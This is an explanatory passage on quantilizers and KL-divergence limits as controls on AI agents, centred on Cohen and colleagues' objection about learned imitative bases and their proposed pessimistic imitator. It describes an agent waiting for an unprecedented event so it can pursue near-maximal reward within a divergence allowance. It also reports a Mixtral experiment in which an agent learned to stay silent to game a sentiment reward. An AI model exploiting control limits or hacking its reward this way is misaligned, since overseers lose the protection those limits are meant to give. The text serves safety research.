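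An agent that quantilizes separately at each of T steps can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it is under the base policy. Suppose a harm occurs only if the agent takes a certain shortcut six times in a row, and the base policy takes it 10% of the time at each step. The base policy causes the harm once in a million episodes. If the shortcut always ranks highest, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it every time and causes the harm with certainty. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a method caps the probability ratio at every step, the increase it allows also multiplies across steps.

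The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once over the whole episode, which brings the factor back to 1/q. For example, a language model could draw 100 complete answers from the base and return the one with the highest score. No answer is then more than 100 times as likely as before, whatever its length. Choosing from the better half of the possibilities at every word at most doubles the probability of each word, but over a 20-word answer the factor could reach about a million.

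For an agent that reacts to its surroundings, choosing for a whole episode means choosing a policy. *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* warns that a naive search over all policies soon becomes intractable, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids that search by assuming a form of independence between the costs at different steps. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and produces a policy that needs no memory beyond the current state. The independence assumption excludes harms like the six shortcuts, where each action is harmless by itself.

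Heitzig's project gives its agents targets, called aspirations, which remove the pressure towards extreme scores. But a target alone does not limit how much more often the agent does something harmful than a trusted policy would. The agent might also have another system do the maximising, which is outside the project's scope. MIRI's summary offers a partial answer for quantilizers, which will rarely delegate to a maximiser if the base rarely does.

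### When the base is a learned imitation

Often nobody can write down the trusted policy, so the operator trains a model to imitate people and uses that as the base. Language models are the main example. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers while penalising departures from the original model. The usual measure of departure is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the base's, averaged over what the new policy does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

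A cap of 1/q on the ratio keeps the divergence at or below ln(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. A limit on the divergence itself is weaker, because the policy can concentrate the permitted divergence on one unusual behaviour. Under a 10-nat limit, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76%.

Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting an agent's divergence from a base policy fails when the base policy only imitates people. Suppose people never recommend a certain dose, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because the evidence doesn't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

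Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be changed to say that the people will start pursuing near-maximal reward once some unprecedented event happens. The two versions have made identical predictions so far, so past data cannot distinguish them. The changed version is only slightly longer, by Δ bits, so the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ times as much weight as the original. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue near-maximal reward at a total divergence of about Δ bits.

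Δ is small when the reward and the event are easy to describe. More training data makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The same argument limits what the quantilizer's bound means here, because the bound compares the quantilizer with the imitator, not with the people it imitates. If Δ is 20, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of around one in a million even if no person would make that switch.

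#### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. The agent had a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. When allowed 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the agents' conversations with the base model's and rated the base model's better 85% of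 the time against the 10-nat agents and 89% of the time against the 20-nat agents.

An allowance of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores the student in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably differs more from real people than from the base model. They also found that longer conversations with the same total allowance had at least as high a share of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was lower. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

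#### How far the objection reaches

The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. No real system can run the ideal imitator, either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, and they discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned too little. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it earns a high reward, so the claim that near-optimal policies are simple remains untested in practice.

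Their allowances were much looser than a typical quantilizer's. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole conversations could do something at most once in 220 conversations if the base does it once in 22,000. If Δ is 100 bits rather than 20, the ideal imitator's minimum probability for the switch is negligible even after a 100-fold increase. The objection is therefore most serious for loose limits and for agents that operate long enough to meet many new situations.

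It also matters less when the fallback is a program whose probabilities the operator knows exactly, like the slow warehouse policy, because there is then no imitation error. The program may still do harm in situations its designers never considered.

For learned bases, Cohen and colleagues recommend a *pessimistic imitator*, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the people. If three such models assign a dose probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the people's own. A limit on divergence from the imitator then implies the same limit on divergence from the people, and the same is true of a cap on the ratio.

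These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the models disagree completely, it can't act at all. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The probability of asking must therefore approach zero, but it may do so slowly. If it falls like 1/√t, for example, the sum is finite, but the agent still makes about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same possibility.
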